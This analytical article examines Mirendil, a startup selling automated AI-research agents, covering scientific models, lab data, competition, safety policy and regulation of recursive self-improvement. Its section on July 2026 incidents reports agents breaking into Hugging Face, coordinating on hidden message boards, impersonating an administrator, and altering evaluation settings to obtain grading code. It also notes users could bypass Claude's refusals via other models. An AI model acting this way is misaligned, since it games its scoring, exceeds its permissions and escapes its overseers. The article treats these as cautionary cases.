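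Collecting the data took much longer than ten months. The model draws on WW-FINGERS, an international network of dementia-prevention studies that grew out of a Finnish trial begun in 2009. Researchers had to recruit people in many countries, test their memory and follow them for years, which no amount of computing could have sped up.

The result is hard to judge. The Picower Institute reported "4× more accurate preclinical diagnosis" than earlier methods on the network's data. If accuracy means the share of correct answers, the earlier methods can't have been right more than 25% of the time, so the figure probably refers to some other measure. The institute also reported that the model was 130% better at sorting people by how they would respond to treatment. Neither figure shows how well the model works for patients outside the network, but others can test this because its parameters and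 training code are public.

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, is a useful comparison in materials science because a laboratory tested one of its designs. MatterGen proposes new crystals by starting from a random arrangement of atoms and adjusting their types and positions step by step until they form a plausible structure. Researchers can request a particular property, such as stiffness. More than twenty people wrote the paper. They trained the model on about 600,000 crystal structures from public databases that other scientists had compiled, mostly with properties calculated by computer instead of measured.

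The researchers asked MatterGen for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory in Shenzhen made one of the proposed crystals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals, an encouraging result within 16% of the target. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the compound wasn't new, because chemists had reported it in 1972 and it was in MatterGen's training data under a slightly different formula. The model could generate thousands of candidates, but it took specialists and a laboratory to make one and establish what it was.

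This work needed much the same expertise as the Alzheimer's project and had much the same division between quick and slow steps. Lor's agents might have saved both teams months of programming, but they couldn't have followed the Finnish volunteers or baked the powder in Shenzhen.

### Is experimental data the real shortage?

Several companies have concluded that they should automate the laboratory. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is building robotic laboratories for materials science. Its founders argue that AI companies have nearly used up the text on the internet and that papers seldom report failed experiments. A model's training papers may include a hundred recipes that produced a superconductor and none of the thousands that failed, whereas a robotic laboratory can record both.

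Lila Sciences is making a similar bet in several fields at once and has raised more than half a billion dollars, according to Tech Brew (2025). Two of its scientists, Andy Beam and Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli, described its automated laboratories as an "infinite token generator" for training scientific models, according to the podcast summary in Web Directions' *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*. The phrase is a little optimistic, since each token requires chemicals and machine time. But Lila can choose the experiments most useful for training the model, which nobody can do with old papers.

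The most prominent recent convert is Jeff Dean, who left Google in August after 27 years. He co-founded Discovery Loop to automate complex scientific experiments from start to finish, according to BEP Research. Google has invested in Discovery Loop and supplies its first year of computing, so it is backing both this approach and Mirendil's.

A drug-chemistry contest gives some direct evidence that data matter more than computing power. Teams had to predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a molecule, and whether it is toxic. The organisers kept the measured answers secret until the teams had submitted their predictions. The startup Inductive Bio came first among more than 370 entries, ahead of Merck and Nvidia. Obvious Ventures attributed the win to more than a billion tokens of experimental chemistry data pooled by a group of biotech companies, rather than to more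 chips or a bigger model. As an investor in Inductive, Obvious has reason to favour this explanation, but Nvidia is very unlikely to have lost for lack of chips or machine-learning engineers.

*Uneven Frontiers*, an article from Mirendil's seed investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes the related point that most of a drug candidate's value comes from evidence that it works in people. Pharmaceutical companies often pay tens of millions of dollars upfront for a candidate before human trials, but may pay hundreds of millions or even billions after good results in a mid-stage trial. The article also predicts that AI-enabled drug design will become widely available, which would be good for Mirendil's mission but would make it harder for the company to charge much for drug design.

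Mirendil has not announced a laboratory of its own. This is reasonable for such a small company, since it avoids the cost of robots that may suit only one field, but it leaves Mirendil dependent on customers who already have data or can produce more. Its agents could still help those customers waste fewer experiments. For example, they could work out which fifty of a thousand possible alloys are most worth making, which would be valuable to a laboratory that can make only ten a week.

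### Would a general model be enough?

The other objection is that scientists won't need their own models, because general ones such as Claude and GPT are already good enough or soon will be. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to win these customers. Anthropic made the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute founding partners in a programme that uses Claude to plan and carry out experiments. It also launched Claude Science, a research tool with grants of up to $30,000 for selected teams, according to SentiSense's *Anthropic Launches AI Tools for Scientific Research and Drug Discovery*. An epidemiologist in San Francisco who tested the tool reported analysing genetic variants linked to a brain tumour in about a tenth of the usual time.

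OpenAI released a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in April with the drug company Novo Nordisk as its first partner. *Five Tech Giants Just Split Drug Discovery in Five* (van Rijmenam, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bio Discovery, released the same month, offers more than 40 ready-made biological models and connects users to laboratories that can test the results. A biologist who finds a suitable model among them has no reason to train another.

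Anthropic is going further by starting its own drug programmes for neglected diseases, according to The Decoder. In the same article, Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, estimated that new AI models could shorten drug development from twelve years to seven or eight. He also thought that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%, so that a company would need to test about six candidates for each approved drug instead of twelve or thirteen. But these safety predictions, which would save the most money, depend on toxicity data.

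General language models and specialised scientific models do different jobs. Claude can read papers, suggest a hypothesis and write an analysis program. It has no special ability to estimate, from the levels of 3,000 proteins in a blood sample, when somebody will develop dementia, because that relationship is in patient data and mostly not in text. So custom models will probably remain useful. They can also be small enough to run where the data are. Researchers in more than 40 countries can work with FINGERS-7B in the secure cloud that hosts it, without moving patients' records.

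But this alone doesn't save Mirendil's business, because a general model can also build the specialised one, as Claude Mythos 5 did in June with its model of animal cells. SandboxAQ combines the two in another way. Its models for drugs and materials learn from laboratory data and scientific equations, and customers used to need specialised scientists and complex code to run them. *SandboxAQ Wants to Make Its Models Easier to Use* (Gormley, 2026) reports that the company therefore connected them to Claude. This confirms that the staff shortage Mirendil talks about is real, but it also means that a chemist may be able to solve it with a Claude subscription.

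Mirendil's best chance in science is with organisations that have unusual data and enough of it to train on, such as a hospital network with 20 years of scans or a manufacturer with records of every failed alloy. No ready-made model will fit their data exactly, and Lor can spread the work of comparing hundreds of model designs over many agents. These organisations would still have to find Lor better than using Claude directly, and since Lor can itself run on Claude, the advantage would have to come from the platform.

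## Risks and rules for a company that sells automated AI research

Mirendil's founders and their former employer, Anthropic, both expect AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic has warned that a model rewriting its own code without oversight could escape human control. But Neyshabur and Mehta call self-improvement the "shortest path" to faster science, according to The Next Web, and think people can supervise it rather than avoid it. Because Mirendil plans to sell the technology, much of that supervision would fall to its customers.

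### The argument for wide access

Wright reported that Mirendil objects less to self-improving AI than to the few rich laboratories that control it. Science depends on researchers building on each other's work, which they can't do if a company keeps that work to itself. Hamid wrote that frontier AI research should be "in everyone's hands", so that people who know a problem well can keep working on it. Mirendil said in November that it wanted one person to be able to do what used to take a team, and a team to do what used to take an institution. A doctor with records of a rare disease would gain a lot from that, but so would someone with bad intentions working alone.

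The founders don't think this is a reason to restrict access. They recommend safer implementation instead, according to Summify's *The Case for AI That Improves Itself* (2026), an AI-written summary of their interview with Andreessen Horowitz.

Other supporters of wide access are more worried about power. A proposal on Willison's weblog would forbid the laboratory with the best model to use it for frontier research, while giving everyone else access. This could plausibly stop any laboratory from running away with the lead, but the proposal's claim that the frontier would stand still "by definition" is implausible. A rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the original leader could then use that one to overtake the rival, so the frontier would keep moving while the gap between laboratories shrank. Mirendil's plan has the same weakness, since it could both spread power more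 evenly and speed up the race.

Jeff Clune, who works at Mirendil's competitor Recursive, takes the risks more seriously than most people who sell this technology. He argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that self-improving AI is inevitable and probably very beneficial, so careful people should build it, and that it could also help make AI safer. But even if it is inevitable, another well-funded company may make it arrive sooner. The argument works best for a company that is clearly more careful than its competitors.

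### Can people keep up with the agents?

In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen argues that automating AI research could lead to a failure of alignment, in which AI systems don't pursue the goals people intend, and that humanity couldn't recover from it. He gives three reasons: oversight breaks down at scale, AI systems that do AI research improve their own ability to do it, and alignment research speeds up less than capabilities research.

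Automated researchers can write more than a human supervisor can read. Resolution's agents wrote 300 million tokens in their week on Hironaka's proof. At 250 words a minute, a person reads roughly 800,000 tokens in a 40-hour week, so checking everything in a week would take about 375 full-time readers. A lone supervisor would need a summary 375 times shorter than the original, or 750 times shorter if the output doubled. Other AI systems can write the summaries, but then the supervisor has to trust those systems.

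That proof was an unusually favourable case, because Lean could check the result without anyone reading the agents' working. Experiments in AI research have no such checker. Agents can quickly improve results that are easy to measure, like the speed of a kernel or the error of a model, but it is much harder to measure whether a model would behave well when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it. This difference is probably the best reason to expect alignment research to fall behind.

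Mirendil's business gives it a reason to move in the direction that worries Lermen. According to Summify, the founders want systems in which twice as many agents solve a problem twice as fast, and they think even small reductions in human oversight greatly improve efficiency. They are right about the efficiency, since one person can't answer questions from 300 agents all day. But a company that treats each question as a delay will be tempted to remove some that matter.

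People inside the large laboratories share some of these worries. On 6 September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to Turing Post. *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Road to Superintelligence* (Forrest) discusses "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers and reports that those at the top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other.

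Selling the technology makes a serious accident more likely because more organisations will run such agents. If each organisation had a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and the accidents were independent, the chance of at least one that year would be about 10% with five organisations and about 87% with 100. Rules against misuse don't help much, because a careless customer can cause an accident without meaning any harm.

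However, most of the customers Mirendil describes couldn't cause the accident that Lermen fears. A biology department with 20 chips can train a model of protein sequences but not a successor to Claude. The case for caution is much stronger for customers with thousands of chips, and Mirendil could treat them differently. A small customer's agents might still break into somebody else's computers, which takes far less computing than training a successor to Claude.

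### The OpenAI incidents of July 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

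On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers as well. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

This is relevant to Lor because its users also give agents a score to improve. In the earlier robot-arm example, an agent that found the final test data could train the model on them and report that it was nearly perfect. The engineers should therefore keep the test on a computer the agents can't reach and run it themselves.

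Isolating agents from one another also matters. Stopping one agent does little if it has already left instructions for hundreds of others, so an operator needs a way to stop them all at once and a record of their actions that the agents can't edit. Each agent should have only the passwords and permissions its job requires, so one that cleans vibration readings shouldn't have access to the company's email.

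Checking names isn't enough either. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May they created an account with the administrator's name, except that one letter was replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" for such agents because it makes them sound human and obscures other important issues. One such issue is surely what the company running the agents knew, and when. Moody wrote in September that OpenAI seemed to have known about the wiki for months without disclosing it.

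Outsiders learned about the break-in slowly too. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, that OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and that in August it proved much worse than the first announcements implied. The July incidents show that a leading laboratory with far more staff than Mirendil failed to contain its agents, though they are far from proving the book's claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to Turing Post, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning work afterwards and said it could not assume that safety work would keep up.

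### What Mirendil has published about safety

Mirendil doesn't appear to have published a safety policy, a system card for Fern or rules for using Lor. Its November funding announcement doesn't mention safety, and the page's menu and footer don't link to a safety page or terms of use. The company may have given its invited testers rules in private, and a test with few users needs less paperwork than a general release. But it had already presented Fern and offered developers early access.

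Some rules apply to Lor anyway, because it can run other companies' models. When an agent in Lor uses Claude, Anthropic's terms and classifiers apply, including the restriction on frontier language-model development. If Claude refuses a request, the user has an obvious reason to switch to Fern or an open model, where those classifiers are gone and only Mirendil's own controls are left.

A useful policy could be short. It would specify which dangerous abilities Mirendil tests for before releasing a model, who may run hundreds of agents, what those agents can connect to, whom the company tells when something goes wrong, and what happens when a customer wants to train a very large model. Mirendil uses Lor itself, so it could answer most of these questions today. Doing so would make its claim that self-improvement can be supervised easier to believe.

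### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic announced three measures on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

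The 14-day wait delays the step that turns automated research into self-improvement, when a new model starts to work on its successor. It presumably gives Anthropic time to find problems before the model has much influence on the next one. The wait slows research only modestly. If a new model makes research 20% faster, researchers using the old model for those 14 days do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days.

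A small burden also suggests a small effect on the overall pace. The AI Futures Project estimated in December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The 14-day wait is probably more useful for testing than for slowing development.

Mirendil has announced nothing comparable. It could easily adopt such a wait for Fern's successors, and with only one or two new models a year, the waits would hardly affect its work. Extending the wait to customers would be harder, because those who pay for Lor will want the newest model on the first day.

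### The thresholds in Europe and California

The main laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Whatever its revenue, the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model and protect it against theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it has a similar impact. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

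California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have stricter duties, including publishing a safety framework that covers the risks of using their models internally.

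The earlier rough cost estimates ($4 million for the final run of Mirendil-Base, $18 million for Large and $80 million for XL) give an idea of where Mirendil's models fall.

| Model | Estimated operations | EU threshold of 10²⁵ | California threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil-Base | 3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Mirendil-Base-Large | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Slightly above | Below |
| Mirendil-Base-XL | 6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

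Mirendil-Base would probably stay below the European threshold even if the whole $10 million had gone into the final run. Large could fall on either side, since slightly slower chips would put it below. XL is very likely above the European threshold, and training it on twice as much text would put it above California's too.

The European duties depend on whether Mirendil offers the model in the EU, for money or for free. Even Mirendil-Base would then probably count as a general-purpose model, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at 10²³ operations for models that produce text. Mirendil would have to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market.

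Mirendil is much further from California's $500 million revenue threshold. To pass it, the company would need more than 5,000 customers paying $100,000 a year. Google is an investor, but its revenue would count toward the threshold only if it controlled Mirendil. So Mirendil could spend about $140 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, use it internally to design the next one, and still not have to publish a safety framework in California.

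Lor falls largely outside these thresholds, which are based on the operations used to train a model, not the number of agents a platform runs. If a customer trains a new model with Lor, the customer is normally the developer. If the customer adapts an existing model, under the Commission's guidelines it becomes the new provider only when the changes take more than a third of the original training compute. Changes that large would cost over $1 million for a model like Mirendil-Base, so a hospital spending $10,000 would reasonably fall far below the threshold. But a hundred customers could each run hundreds of agents with internet access without any of them reaching a threshold.

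Early in 2026, the policy writer Dean W. Ball noted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that no specific law limited what laboratories could do with the systems that self-improvement produces. He still opposed new standards for the time being because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, was more hopeful about proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He compared them to fitting a car with pedals and sensors, so that the industry could slow down or change course in a crisis. Mirendil would be a good place to try such monitoring, because a platform that runs all its users' agents can measure how much research they do without people.

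### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to a November article in *Reason*. That month, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement alone a priority for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

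The effect of rules on Mirendil would depend almost entirely on how they define recursive self-improvement. Huang points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loop may be weak, partial and heavily supervised, so no natural point separates ordinary use of AI tools from self-improvement. The table shows how three possible definitions would affect the company.

| Activity | Ban only without human direction | Ban on building AI that is better at AI research | Ban on using AI to build any AI |
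|---|---|---|---|
| A biologist uses Lor to build a disease model | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| A researcher and agents build Fern's successor | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Agents build Fern's successor by themselves | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

The first definition would let Mirendil continue much as it does now, because a researcher still chooses the research directions. It would also be easy to evade. A company could employ one person to approve whatever 300 agents propose, and a court would have to decide whether that person is directing the research.

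The last definition would end Mirendil's business, but it would also forbid a hospital from using Claude to write the code for a small diagnostic model, which Congress is unlikely to want.

Under the middle definition, Mirendil could still sell Lor to scientists but would have to stop using it to improve Fern. It would keep the scientific customers it was founded to serve but lose the self-improving laboratory its investors paid for. The large laboratories would face the same ban, so Mirendil could end up with weaker models but also face less of a threat from its competitors' next models.
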